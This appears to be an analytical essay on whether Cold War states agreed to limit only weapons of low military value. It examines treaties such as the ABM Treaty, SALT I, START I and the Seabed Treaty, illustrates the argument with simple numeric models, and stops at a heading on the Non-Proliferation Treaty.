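# Low military value as a precondition for Cold War cooperation on dangerous technologies, and what it implies for AI

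## The Cold War agreements and the claim about military value

The Cold War was the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union that ran from the late 1940s until the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. The United States led the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), its alliance with countries in Western Europe and North America, and the Soviet Union led the Warsaw Pact, its alliance with the communist governments of Eastern Europe. The two sides never fought each other directly, but they prepared for war by building tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, as well as chemical and biological weapons. In the same decades, they signed a series of agreements to restrict some of these weapons.

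The Cold War rivals agreed to limits fairly early for biological weapons and for warheads on the seabed, but for tanks in Europe only when the Cold War was nearly over. One explanation is the low-value thesis, which holds that rivals agree to give up or limit a weapon only when they think it adds little to their military power. People mean several different things by this thesis, and some versions are much easier to refute than others.

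### What arms control covers

Most later writers start from the definition of arms control by Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, two American strategists. In a 1961 passage reprinted in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), they argue that even potential enemies share some interests. Both sides want to avoid an accidental war, spend less on preparing for war, and limit the violence if war comes. Schelling and Halperin counted any military cooperation that served those interests as arms control, including telephone hotlines as well as missile treaties. For the question of military value, a narrower definition is more useful, in which arms control means restraint that states agree on in developing, holding, deploying or using weapons. The goal of disarmament, by contrast, is to have fewer weapons. Larsen and Wirtz's *Arms Control and Cooperative Security* (2009) points out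 that an arms control agreement could even let states build more of some weapons if that made a crisis less likely to end in war.

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, sort arms control agreements by the stage at which they apply. Non-proliferation agreements try to keep a technology from spreading. Bans forbid states to make or hold a weapon, while limits cap how many they may have. Rules on use govern only what armies do in wartime. The 1925 Geneva Protocol, for instance, forbade the use of gas and bacteria in war but let states go on stockpiling both. Several Cold War treaties kept weapons out of a particular place, such as Antarctica or the moon. The superpowers also sometimes showed restraint without a treaty, as when both cancelled their anti-satellite programmes in the 1980s.

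The table lists the main agreements by year of signature. The last was signed just after the Cold War, but the blocs had negotiated over it throughout the 1980s.

| Agreement | Year | What it restrained | On-site inspection | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | 1959 | Military activity in Antarctica | Yes | In force |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | No | In force; tests moved underground |
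| Outer Space Treaty | 1967 | Weapons of mass destruction in space; any weapon on the moon | Only on the moon | In force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 1968 | Spread of nuclear weapons beyond five states | Yes, in states without the bomb | In force; North Korea left |
| Seabed Treaty | 1971 | Weapons of mass destruction on the seabed beyond 12 miles from shore | No; states observe for themselves | In force |
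| Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) | 1972 | Developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons | No | In force; the Soviet Union broke it |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972 | Number of launchers for long-range missiles | No; satellites | Five-year term, which both sides then extended |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972 | Missile defences, to two sites each and later one | No; satellites | United States withdrew in 2002 |
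| Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD) | 1977 | Altering the environment as a weapon | No | In force |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1987 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Yes | United States withdrew in 2019, after Russian violations |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty | 1990 | Numbers of tanks, guns and aircraft in Europe | Yes | Russia suspended it in 2007; since abandoned |
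| START I | 1991 | Numbers of long-range missiles, bombers and their warheads | Yes | Expired in 2009 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) | 1993 | Developing, producing, stockpiling and using chemical weapons | Yes | In force; Syria broke it |

Agreements that remain in force vary in how well they function. The NPT's 2026 review conference deadlocked over Iran (Goodman 2026, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*), after similar deadlocks in 2015 and 2022. The line of treaties that began with SALT I ended when New START expired in February 2026 without a successor.

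The inspection column is about verification, the means by which parties judge whether others are keeping an agreement. On-site inspection is only one such means. Under SALT I and the ABM Treaty, each side relied on its own satellites and sensors, known as national technical means, and did not have to admit inspectors. The BWC has weaker verification. Its 187 parties should file yearly reports on themselves, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), but the convention has no strong central authority.

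Weak verification of this kind is common. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) reviewed 128 treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% have no oversight. The more demanding regimes mostly cover nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, but only two major ones on anything else since the Second World War, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. This is roughly what we would expect if governments worry more about cheating when a weapon matters more, though missile silos are also unusually easy to count by satellite.

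Arms control agreements are rare. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 since 1713, which makes them only somewhat more common than wars between states. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2020) attributes this mainly to the difficulty of monitoring, which must reveal enough to reassure a rival but not so much that it endangers the inspected state. The low-value thesis instead attributes it to the military value of the weapons.

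### Three versions of the thesis

Military value here means what a state believes it would lose in war, deterrence or bargaining by going without a weapon. A weapon is marginal if its holder believes it would lose little militarily by giving it up, and central if the state's defence or deterrence rests chiefly on it. Many weapons fall in between. A weapon's value depends largely on substitutability, which is how well other weapons can do its job. For example, a government with missiles aboard submarines loses little by promising not to fix warheads to the ocean floor, however destructive those warheads would be.

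Only the thing a state gives up has to be of low military value, and that can be much less than the whole weapon. SALT I dealt with intercontinental missiles, about as central a weapon as either superpower had, but it only stopped construction of new launchers for them. The United States had 1,054 launchers at the time and the Soviet Union had 1,618, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2022). Both kept them all, so each gave up very little.

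The loss also has to be measured on its own, without subtracting the benefit of what the other side gives up. Scharre and Lamberth describe governments as weighing their desire to keep a weapon against their desire to deny it to their adversaries. If "value" meant the net result of that weighing, the thesis would say only that governments sign agreements they expect to gain from, which nobody disputes and no case could refute.

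With value pinned down in this way, the thesis comes in three strengths.

The *necessity version*, which is the thesis in its plain form, holds that rivals never reach and keep an agreement on a weapon unless both think the weapon marginal. It would be refuted by one clear case in which the parties honoured an agreement that took away a weapon at least one of them had thought central. One side is enough because an agreement needs the consent of both. The obvious candidate is the INF Treaty, which eliminated missiles that, in the Congressional Research Service's judgement, both superpowers regarded as modern and effective.

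The *sufficiency version* is the converse claim that if rivals think a weapon marginal, they will agree to restrain it. Few people would defend this outright, but anyone who explains a treaty by low value alone assumes it, since low value should then have led to a treaty on every other equally dispensable weapon. A weapon that both sides thought marginal and still failed to restrain would refute it. Such cases should not be hard to find, because states lose little by giving up a marginal weapon but may also see little reason to negotiate over it.

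The *likelihood version* says only that agreement is more probable when value is low. This is closest to what most careful writers actually hold. *The Tragedy of Productivity (2025)*, a paper on coordination failures in labour markets and AI governance, has the limited strategic value of chemical and biological weapons making restraint on them "easier". Scharre and Lamberth call military value the most important influence on whether states want arms control, and then add that it would be oversimplified to think no useful weapon can be banned. (Colin Gray, a strategist of the hard realist school, went much further than any of them. In the paradox that Bauer quotes, arms control is impossible when needed and unnecessary when possible.)

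No single case can refute the likelihood version, because testing it requires comparing rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that historians listed 20 weapons that rivals had thought marginal and 20 they had thought central, and found that agreements had restrained 12 of the marginal ones and 4 of the central ones. The 4 restrained central weapons would be enough to refute the necessity version, and the 8 unrestrained marginal weapons would refute the sufficiency version. But the results would fit the likelihood version fairly well, since agreements would have restrained 60% of the marginal weapons and 20% of the central ones. The results would count against it only if the two rates were about equal or the rate for central weapons were higher.

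A list of treaties is not enough to calculate those rates, because it omits the failures. The comparison must also include talks that collapsed and weapons that nobody tried to negotiate about. Even a large gap between the rates would leave room for doubt, since marginal weapons may differ from central ones in other ways that make agreement easier. For example, giving up warheads on the ocean floor under the Seabed Treaty was no great loss, but American negotiators also argued that an installation for them would be too large and elaborate to hide. Either low military value or easy checking could explain the treaty, so it is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

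### Signing, keeping and changing course

"Agreement" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean that governments sign a treaty, that they keep it, or that they behave differently because of it, and a treaty may succeed by one of these standards and fail by another. Moscow signed the BWC but went on making biological weapons in secret, so the treaty succeeded only by the first standard. The opposite happened with the neutron bomb, a nuclear weapon that kills people while leaving buildings largely intact. No treaty covered it, yet neither superpower built a large force of them.

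The most important distinction for the low-value thesis is between complying with a treaty and changing behaviour because of it. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) illustrates this with a story about school orchestras. A school board member finds that orchestras with few rehearsals play no more wrong notes at concerts than the others, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She overlooks that the orchestras with few rehearsals were playing easier pieces. States choose their treaties much as orchestras choose their pieces, so near-perfect compliance may show only that they promised things they were going to do anyway. Downs and colleagues therefore measure "depth of cooperation", the extent to which a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

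SALT I was shallow by that measure. The United States had no new land-based launchers under construction, the Soviet Union could finish the ones it was building, and both could add missiles at sea. SALT II, which the two sides signed in 1979 and the US Senate never approved, would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the Cold War agreements rarely forced either side to significantly change its planned nuclear forces.

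The INF, CFE and START I treaties went deeper, and START I cut warheads by about 40 percent. Downs and colleagues are hesitant even about these treaties, because the estimate of what Moscow would have done without them is based on the behaviour of a political system that was disappearing when they were signed. A reforming Soviet government might have made some of those cuts anyway.

A treaty is a counterexample to the necessity version only if it is deep and both sides keep it. A treaty that leaves a central weapon as it was does not qualify, even if both sides observe it faithfully, and neither does one that a party signs and then secretly ignores.

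A state may also give up a weapon before it joins the treaty banning it. NTI, an American security organisation, looked at 44 countries and judged that 23 had, or probably had, a biological weapons programme at some point. Most of the 23 had abandoned theirs by the time they joined the BWC. Their signatures are consistent with the weapons having low military value, but we can learn little from them about what an agreement can get a state to do.

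### Measuring value before the ban

A weapon that has been banned for decades has no budget, no trained units and no place in war plans, so it looks marginal whether or not it was when states banned it. The fact that no army relies on it now therefore doesn't show that it always had low military value. Inferring low value from the ban and then using that low value to explain the ban is circular, and it makes the low-value thesis true of every successful treaty by definition.

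In hindsight, Antarctica and the moon seem like trivial things to have given up, and Scharre and Lamberth count the low value of putting weapons there among the reasons the bans on doing so succeeded. But Brookings (2016) describes the Antarctic, Outer Space and test ban treaties as closing off competition that either superpower might have found hard to resist if the other had gone ahead. Both views may be right, because a base on the moon could be worth little in itself and still be very hard to forgo once a rival has one.

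The thesis depends on what governments believed about a weapon's military value before they agreed, even if they were mistaken, because those beliefs determined what they were willing to give up. The better evidence of those beliefs is what governments spent on the weapon, the targets they assigned to it and what officials told one another in private. Public statements from the time of signing are less reliable, since a president who needs Senate approval for a treaty has an incentive to play down the weapon's value, and a general who wants to keep the weapon has an incentive to exaggerate it.

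Some of the treaties in the table fail this test for a simpler reason, which is that the weapons did not exist yet. Nobody had warheads on the seabed in 1971, and the environmental warfare that ENMOD forbids was mostly a worry about future technology. Governments in that position can't know what they are giving up. They may agree easily because no military unit or manufacturer has a stake in the weapon yet, or they may refuse because it could turn out to be decisive. The weapons' military value was unknown rather than low, so these treaties support the thesis less than they appear to.

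The date at which military value is judged also matters. NATO and the Warsaw Pact negotiated over cuts to conventional forces through the 1970s and 1980s without success, then quickly agreed the CFE Treaty as the Soviet position in Eastern Europe collapsed. A historian who judges the value of Moscow's tank armies to it in 1980 could well reach a different answer from one who judges it in 1990, and the two would then disagree about whether the treaty supports the claim.

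## The case that states give up only weapons they can do without

Some of the best evidence for the low-value thesis comes from weapons whose military value changed while the objections to them stayed the same. In 1899, governments meeting at The Hague agreed to a five-year ban on dropping bombs from balloons. They renewed it in 1907, by which time the aeroplane existed, but France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not ratify the renewal, even though bombing from the air was no less cruel than before (Watts 2015, *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*). The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof concludes in a 2015 article that states were fairly willing to give up bombing from balloons and far less willing once they could bomb from aeroplanes. This is only one case, and nobody in 1907 had yet fought a war with aeroplanes, so governments were acting on what they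 expected aeroplanes to become.

Sean Watts, an American law professor, studied attempts to regulate weapons under the law of war, from poison and crossbows to nuclear bombs, and identified six traits that seem to affect how those attempts turn out. He considers effectiveness probably the most important. An effective weapon may reach enemies that an army could not reach before, or it may win a battle or even a war. Flamethrowers, for example, reach soldiers inside bunkers, and they remain lawful against enemy troops despite long campaigns over the burns they cause. The other traits are novelty, deployment (how far armed forces have already built the weapon into their operations), disruptiveness to the existing military or social order, notoriety with the public, and medical compatibility (whether a field hospital can treat the wounds). States readily banned weapons that leave fragments invisible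 to X-rays, but they have resisted most limits on ordinary bullets.

Crootof lists eight factors that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed. It helps if the weapon causes needless suffering, cannot be aimed at soldiers alone, is ineffective, or does a job that other weapons can do. It also helps if the ban is clear and narrow, if earlier rules covered something similar, if the public campaigns for it, and if enough of the states that matter commit to it. Crootof does not rank the factors, but she reports that most failed bans covered weapons that worked extremely well and did what nothing else at the time could do. She also quotes a 1928 writer who thought that states restrict a weapon "in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness".

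Both scholars mainly ask when states will forbid a weapon or its use in war. So when Watts describes nuclear weapons as remarkably resistant to regulation, despite half a century of treaties about them, he means that no specific rule of the law of war limits their use. The Cold War agreements mostly capped or removed weapons in peacetime, and two rivals may accept a cap on a weapon that neither would agree to outlaw. Crootof concedes this in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015), giving nuclear weapons as her example of something states will regulate but not prohibit.

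Scharre and Lamberth cover more kinds of agreement. They first ask whether states want restraint, which depends on a weapon's military value weighed against its "horribleness". This includes cruel wounds, harm to civilians and the risk of starting a war. They then ask whether restraint is feasible, which depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can obey it and check on one another, and how many of them have to join.

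Scharre and Lamberth's appendix lists attempts at arms control from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the cluster munitions ban of 2008. The early failures seem to support the low-value thesis, since they include attempts to restrict the crossbow, the submarine and the bombing of cities. The 20 Cold War entries fit it less well. Scharre and Lamberth mark only one as unsuccessful, a set of 1980 rules on landmines. They count the SALT and START limits on long-range nuclear weapons as successes, and the INF Treaty as a success during the Cold War. Either rivals can limit weapons that are central to their military power, or some of these agreements required very little, as SALT I did. We can't tell which from the list, because it doesn't rate military value and leaves out the Cold War talks that produced no agreement.

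The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which predates the Cold War, may be the hardest case for the thesis. In it, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy capped the total tonnage of their battleships, the central weapon of the day, and naval limits of this kind lasted for 14 years. The caps followed a fixed ratio (five each for Britain and the United States to three for Japan), so each navy gave up ships but roughly kept its rank. Japan resented its rank and eventually let the treaty lapse.

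States can sometimes ban a useful weapon, and Scharre and Lamberth describe cases such as the expanding bullet, which flattens inside the body. Police forces prefer it because it stops people more reliably and is less likely to pass through and hit a bystander, yet armies have largely kept to a ban dating from 1899. The case shows that banned weapons can be useful, but it is weaker evidence against the low-value thesis, because an army that gives up expanding bullets still has ordinary ones and so loses little. Chemical weapons are harder to reconcile with the thesis, since even the threat of gas slows an army down by forcing its soldiers into masks.

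### Why low value should make agreement easier

Lamberth and Scharre write in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are "not especially valuable". Several mechanisms could produce this pattern.

The simplest reason is that a state loses little by giving up a marginal weapon. The 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently is a clear example. Armies may still use lasers for aiming, as well as "dazzlers" that blind people temporarily, which often serves the same purpose. Crootof points out that governments also knew quite precisely what they were giving up.

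Low military value also limits the damage from cheating. If a rival secretly keeps a weapon that adds little to its strength, the state that kept its word is only slightly worse off. A hidden stock of long-range nuclear missiles, by contrast, could be a catastrophe.

States can therefore accept weak verification for a marginal weapon. Under the Seabed Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and ENMOD, a government that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States and the Soviet Union each had a veto. This procedure was nearly useless for catching either superpower, yet both accepted it in all three treaties. But weak verification doesn't show that a weapon is marginal. Scharre and Lamberth also list a 2002 treaty on American and Russian nuclear warheads, which nobody considers marginal, among the agreements with no formal verification, though both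 governments could still rely on the inspections they had agreed under START I.

The last mechanism is bureaucratic. Few officials will fight to keep a weapon that armed forces have never deployed. Watts finds that states seldom ban weapons they have deployed widely, although it does happen. Campaigners began working against landmines around 1970 and got their treaty in 1997, without the United States, Russia or China, which had invested heavily in the weapon. Finland joined later, then left in 2026 because of the threat from Russia, as the low-value thesis would predict when a weapon becomes useful again. Generals and admirals also had a direct say in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when they often sat in on the conferences that wrote the law of war. Watts finds that the delegates tended to defer to them.

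This last mechanism depends less on military value than it seems to. An army can keep arguing for a weapon it no longer needs, and a weapon that would be decisive may have no one arguing for it if it has not been built. If most of the weapons that states have given up were both marginal and undeployed, the lack of deployment, rather than low military value, could explain why they were easy to give up.

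### Value as a price

None of these writers puts the argument in symbols, but a simple inequality shows how the first three mechanisms fit together. The numbers below are invented and serve only as an illustration. Suppose that a state accepts an agreement if

R > V + qH

where R is what it gains from its rival's restraint, V is what it loses through its own, q is the chance that the rival's cheating goes unseen, and H is the harm if it does.

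Suppose a marginal weapon has R = 3, V = 1, q = 0.5 and H = 2. The right-hand side is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, which is less than R, so the state accepts. For a central weapon with R = 30, V = 20, H = 40 and the same q, the right-hand side is 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 40, which is more than R, so the state refuses. But if better verification cuts q to 0.1, the right-hand side falls to 24 and the state accepts, even though the weapon is as valuable as before.

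The state can tolerate more unseen cheating when giving up the marginal weapon than when giving up the central one. It accepts an agreement on the marginal weapon at any value of q below 1, so it hardly needs to watch its rival. It accepts one on the central weapon only if q is below 0.25. Higher military value therefore makes agreement harder, but doesn't alone determine whether a state will accept. Verification isn't always enough either. If R for the central weapon were 15 instead of 30, the state would refuse even if it could catch every violation, because its own loss of 20 would exceed R.

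Low military value isn't enough to produce a treaty, because a state also gains little when its rival gives up a marginal weapon. If R for the marginal weapon were 1.5 instead of 3, the state would reject the agreement, or more likely nobody would propose it.

Each side has to pass this test separately. Suppose two states, A and B, care only about their power relative to each other. Whatever A loses by giving up its weapon, B gains, so A's V equals B's R, and likewise B's V equals A's R. A will accept only if A's R is greater than A's V. B will accept only if B's R is greater than B's V, which means that A's V is greater than A's R. These conditions cannot both be true, so the two states will never reach an agreement, whether the weapons are useless or decisive. Low military value can reduce what each state loses by agreeing, but an agreement also needs something that both want for its own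 sake, such as lower spending or less risk of an accidental war.

### Colin Gray and political hostility

Colin Gray's scepticism comes close to this limiting case. In *House of Cards*, a 1992 book about arms limitation since the 1920s, he argued that the more motivated states are to fight one another, the less interest they take in limits that matter. *On Deterrence, Defense and Arm Control* (Payne, 2020) quotes him as saying that the political antagonism which makes arms control necessary "is the very reason why arms control must fail". This reasoning underlies his paradox that arms control is "either impossible or unimportant". Gray thought that the naval treaties between the world wars and the nuclear talks from 1969 onwards had both simply followed the state of political relations. Harold Brown, US defence secretary under President Carter, came to much the same view.

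Gray also thought Americans misjudged what Moscow wanted. In a 1982 essay, reprinted in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* (2026), he lists the assumptions Washington took into the SALT talks, including that both sides wanted to spend less on defence and settle on a stable level of weapons. He considered these true of the United States but useless as a guide to the Soviet Union. American negotiators had, in effect, worked out the inequality for the Soviet Union using American preferences.

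Gray's followers at the National Institute for Public Policy, the American think tank he co-founded, apply the argument to the present. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) expects Russia and China to refuse any meaningful limit on the forces they hope to use to displace the United States. Payne comes very close to the low-value thesis in his foreword to Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026), where he scoffs at the idea that hostile states will limit "the capabilities they deem critical to their political goals".

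Gray's claim, however, is about relations between states rather than the value of particular weapons, so its predictions differ from those of the low-value thesis when relations improve. Gray would then expect agreements even on important weapons, since neither side still feels much need for them. The treaty on tanks in Europe, which the two blocs settled as the Cold War was ending, fits his account well. But relations between the superpowers were never so bad that they could agree on nothing. They signed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, while American troops were fighting a North Vietnamese army that Moscow supplied.

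Gray's claim also depends on what "unimportant" means. If hostile states' signing a treaty is enough to show that it was unimportant, then no treaty could count against him. Gray himself did not treat every Cold War treaty as unimportant. He thought the ABM Treaty had served Soviet military purposes by closing off a contest in advanced technology. That would mean hostile rivals can sign an important treaty when one expects to come out ahead and the other misjudges the bargain.

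### Antarctica, orbit, the seabed and the weather

If the low-value thesis is right, the superpowers should have had no serious plans to put weapons in the places where they banned them. The record of what each side had or planned is thin, but it mostly supports Scharre and Lamberth's view that weapons there were of little use.

Neither superpower is known to have had plans for a weapon in Antarctica. Both had research stations there by 1959, and the US Navy supplied the American ones. The Antarctic Treaty allowed this work to continue, because it permits military personnel and equipment to support research. The treaty forbids military manoeuvres, and the US Navy had sent about 4,700 men to Antarctica in 1946 partly to train in polar conditions. But the Navy could train just as well in the Arctic.

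There were at least some ideas for military uses of space. In 1959, US Army planners outlined a moon base in a study called Project Horizon, which Washington never funded. By 1962, American officials were saying publicly that they had no programme to put weapons of mass destruction in orbit. An orbiting bomb passes over its target only occasionally, and it is harder to aim and control than a missile in a silo. Moscow at first sought cuts in short- and medium-range missiles in exchange for the ban, as Scharre and Lamberth report, but then signed without them.

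The Soviet Union kept one orbital weapon that it wanted. From 1969 to 1983 it deployed a missile that could send a nuclear warhead into low orbit and bring it down before it completed an orbit. The Outer Space Treaty bans placing nuclear weapons in orbit, but the American government held that a warhead that never completed an orbit did not violate the treaty.

The seabed negotiations are more revealing, because the two sides disagreed about what to ban. The Soviet Union proposed banning all military equipment from the ocean floor and opening every installation there to inspection. The United States regarded its seabed sensors, which listened for submarines, as essential to its defence, and it would not give them up or let Soviet inspectors near them. It offered to ban only nuclear weapons. The final treaty bans weapons of mass destruction but allows the sensors. Scharre and Lamberth mention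 no missile that either side planned to put on the seabed.

The decision to ban seabed warheads but keep seabed sensors is better evidence for the low-value thesis than the warhead ban alone. Political relations can't explain the difference, because the same two governments were negotiating over the same ocean floor at the same time. Worries about inspection can't explain it either, because the United States could have accepted a wider ban and still refused inspectors. But the bureaucratic explanation would fit as well as the low-value thesis, because the sensors were both valuable and already in place, while the warheads were neither.

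Environmental warfare is different, because one superpower had tried it. Between 1967 and 1972, American aircraft seeded clouds over Laos and Vietnam to lengthen the monsoon and turn North Vietnamese supply routes to mud. The Defense Department later told senators that the results had been limited and unverifiable. In 1972 the United States renounced hostile use of the environment, and five years later both superpowers signed ENMOD, which forbids only environmental changes with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects". Scharre and Lamberth believe that such weapons would undoubtedly have military value, and put their absence down partly to how narrow the ban is. They may be right about what a future technology could do, but the US government's evidence was five years of rainmaking over a real supply line with little to show for it, so in this case at least the low value was more than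 a guess.

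## The case that shared danger brings limits on central weapons

The superpowers also agreed to limit weapons they valued highly. In 1972 they limited missile defences and long-range missiles, and in 1991 they agreed to remove thousands of long-range warheads. The main rival to the low-value thesis is that shared danger led to these treaties. On this view, states limit some of their most important weapons because those weapons endanger their owners as well as their rivals.

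Schelling thought two nuclear powers had something to negotiate over because they cared about more than their relative power. In *The Future of Arms Control* (1961), he treats military preparations, and even war, as activities in which enemies can gain or lose together. Even hardened cold warriors accepted that the superpowers could negotiate about something. Schelling and Halperin made the less obvious claim that the two had strong reasons to cooperate on military policy itself, where the conflict seemed sharpest. The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991), calls this claim the fundamental postulate of arms control.

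### How a defence can make both sides less safe

The argument starts from the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the example of Britain, which needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open but could use the same navy to raid any other country's coast or cut off its trade. Two states that want only to be left alone can therefore end up arming against each other. The dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell weapons for attack from weapons for defence.

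Nuclear weapons made the superpowers mutually vulnerable. Neither could protect its cities, but each could destroy the other even after being struck first. Jervis argues that this works much as a strong defence would, because an attacker can expect to be destroyed in turn. A state in this position can tolerate a little cheating, and it doesn't have to match every new enemy missile as long as enough of its own would survive an attack.

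Mutual vulnerability breaks down if one side can destroy the other's missiles before they leave the ground. A government that wants peace might then fire first because it fears that its rival is about to. Schelling called this "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack". He and Halperin thought the most mischievous feature of the strategic weapons of their day was the advantage they gave to the side that struck first.

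An example with invented numbers shows how such an advantage can arise. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos, each missile carries one warhead, and each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying one silo. A side that fires all 100 destroys about 80 enemy missiles and has none left, while the enemy still has 20, so striking first was a mistake. Now suppose each missile carries ten warheads that can hit separate targets. The attacker can send two warheads at each silo using only 20 missiles. About 4 enemy missiles survive, and the attacker has 80 left. Warheads of this kind, known as MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), therefore make striking first much more tempting.

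Next, suppose the attacker also has a missile defence that can stop 50 warheads. If the enemy fired all its 1,000 warheads first, 950 would get through and the defence would be almost worthless. But the 4 missiles that survive the attacker's first strike carry only 40 warheads, and the defence could stop all of them. So the defence may be useful mainly to a country that strikes first. This gives the enemy a reason to build more missiles, or to fire the ones it has before it loses them. Jervis sums up the reversal by writing that, under deterrence, "offensive weapons are those that provide defense". This is why some arms controllers opposed missile defences around cities but accepted them around silos, where they would help missiles survive to retaliate.

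The example leaves out submarines, which both superpowers had. Missiles at sea were hard to find, and in the 1970s they were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets. Jervis considered them weapons of retaliation for that reason. They also made a successful first strike less likely than it would seem from counting silos alone.

Jervis came to think that the theory was too mechanical. In his 1991 article, he writes that it is hard to find even one war that both sides would have wanted to call off right after it began. Most wars come from political conflicts, which limits on missiles cannot settle. But the theory can be wrong about the usual causes of war and still explain why governments signed treaties, if those governments believed it.

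### The ABM Treaty

The theory makes the odd prediction that two rivals should agree to leave most of their own people undefended against missiles. The ABM Treaty did roughly that by limiting each side to two defence sites, with 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 they reduced the limit to one site.

Some American officials wanted the treaty for the reason the theory predicts. William Rogers, the secretary of state, and Gerard Smith, who ran the US arms control agency, argued that missile defences would upset the balance with Moscow. The Pentagon had different reasons, according to the historian John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018). Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, and his deputy David Packard believed that American electronics and computing would eventually produce a far better missile defence than the Soviet Union could build. In 1969 Laird proposed a dozen major sites.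 The Senate split 50–50 over funding for the first phase, which passed only on the vice-president's casting vote.

Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not pay for all twelve sites soon. They began to favour a strict limit because it would stop Moscow from building sites that Congress would not fund in the United States. In 1970 some senators seemed willing to fund more sites, and the two men regretted the offer they had supported. The Pentagon then demanded four American sites for every Soviet one. President Nixon settled for equal numbers because he and his adviser Henry Kissinger thought Moscow would accept nothing else.

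By the standard of military value before the ban, the United States gave up little, because it was unlikely to have built much missile defence anyway. The system available in 1972 was expensive, many senators doubted that it would work, and Congress was unlikely to fund more than a few sites. The United States opened its one permitted site, in North Dakota, in 1975 and closed it within months. Still, missile defence might have become important, and Laird and Packard clearly thought it would be valuable one day.

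Soviet motives are harder to establish. Moscow at first rejected President Johnson's proposal to limit missile defences, but by 1970 it was pressing for limits itself. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) describes missile defence as the area of greatest Soviet concern in the talks. Soviet leaders may have come to see defences as dangerous to both sides, but they would also have sought limits if they simply expected to lose the race to build them.

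If Gray was right that the treaty served Soviet military purposes, both governments may even have signed because each expected an advantage, which would not require a shared fear of missile defence. Maurer lists such differing forecasts among the ways competitors can reach an agreement.

The theory probably still had some influence. *The emergence of cooperation*, a study of how the idea of arms control spread, gives American experts a key role in creating the understanding that the superpowers came to share. Wolfsthal (2020), a former adviser to President Obama, considers a shared definition of strategic stability essential to making agreements last from 1972 until the mid-2000s. Laird's reasons help explain how the treaty won approval in Washington, but not why later administrations kept it for 30 years.

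### Ceilings and cuts on long-range missiles

SALT I, which the superpowers signed on the same day as the ABM Treaty, is weaker evidence that shared danger brings limits. It froze launchers on land and capped those on submarines at 656 for the United States and 740 for the Soviet Union. These ceilings could rise to 710 and 950 if each side dismantled older launchers.

The bigger problem for the theory is that SALT I put no limit on MIRVs. MIRVs did more than any other weapon to reward a first strike, so two governments worried about shared danger should have wanted to stop them. But the United States already had MIRVs and the Soviet Union had not yet deployed any. The Nixon administration expected to have around 3,200 when the agreement's term ended in 1977. Laird also insisted on new missiles and a new bomber in return for his support. By 1985 Schelling was complaining that arms control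 had "gone off the tracks", because negotiators argued over numbers of weapons while both countries made their missiles more accurate and added warheads.

Maurer (2018) argues in *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control* that this was largely what Washington intended. American leaders used negotiations to cap the kinds of weapon in which the Soviet Union was strong, and raced ahead in the kinds where American technology was better. This is known as competitive arms control. Soviet missiles were larger and more numerous, so a limit on launchers kept Moscow from answering better American warheads with still more missiles. Brendan Green, a political scientist whose book is the subject of H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11*, likewise argues that Washington wanted to limit the number of weapons because it expected to win a competition over their quality.

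SALT II did address multiple warheads, capping the ballistic missiles that carried them at 1,200 a side. It stalled in the Senate, where conservatives objected that it did not limit the size of the Soviet missile force.

START I fits the theory much better. It limited each side to 6,000 warheads, under the treaty's counting rules, on 1,600 missiles and bombers. It also required the Soviet Union to cut the total weight its missiles could carry by nearly 50 percent and to dismantle half of its heavy missiles, which could each carry up to ten warheads and were well suited to destroying silos. The heavy missiles were among the best Soviet weapons, not obsolete or surplus, and were the ones an American president would fear most in a crisis.

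Maurer counts even START I as a competitive success for the United States, which had no heavy missiles to dismantle. That may explain why the United States wanted the treaty, but not why the Soviet Union accepted it. Domestic political change more likely explains the Soviet decision. Jervis, writing in the year of START I, thought that changes inside the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev had done more for arms control than any technical breakthrough or clever idea. Arms control had faced enormous obstacles under earlier Soviet leaders, even though first strikes were just as dangerous then.

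### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

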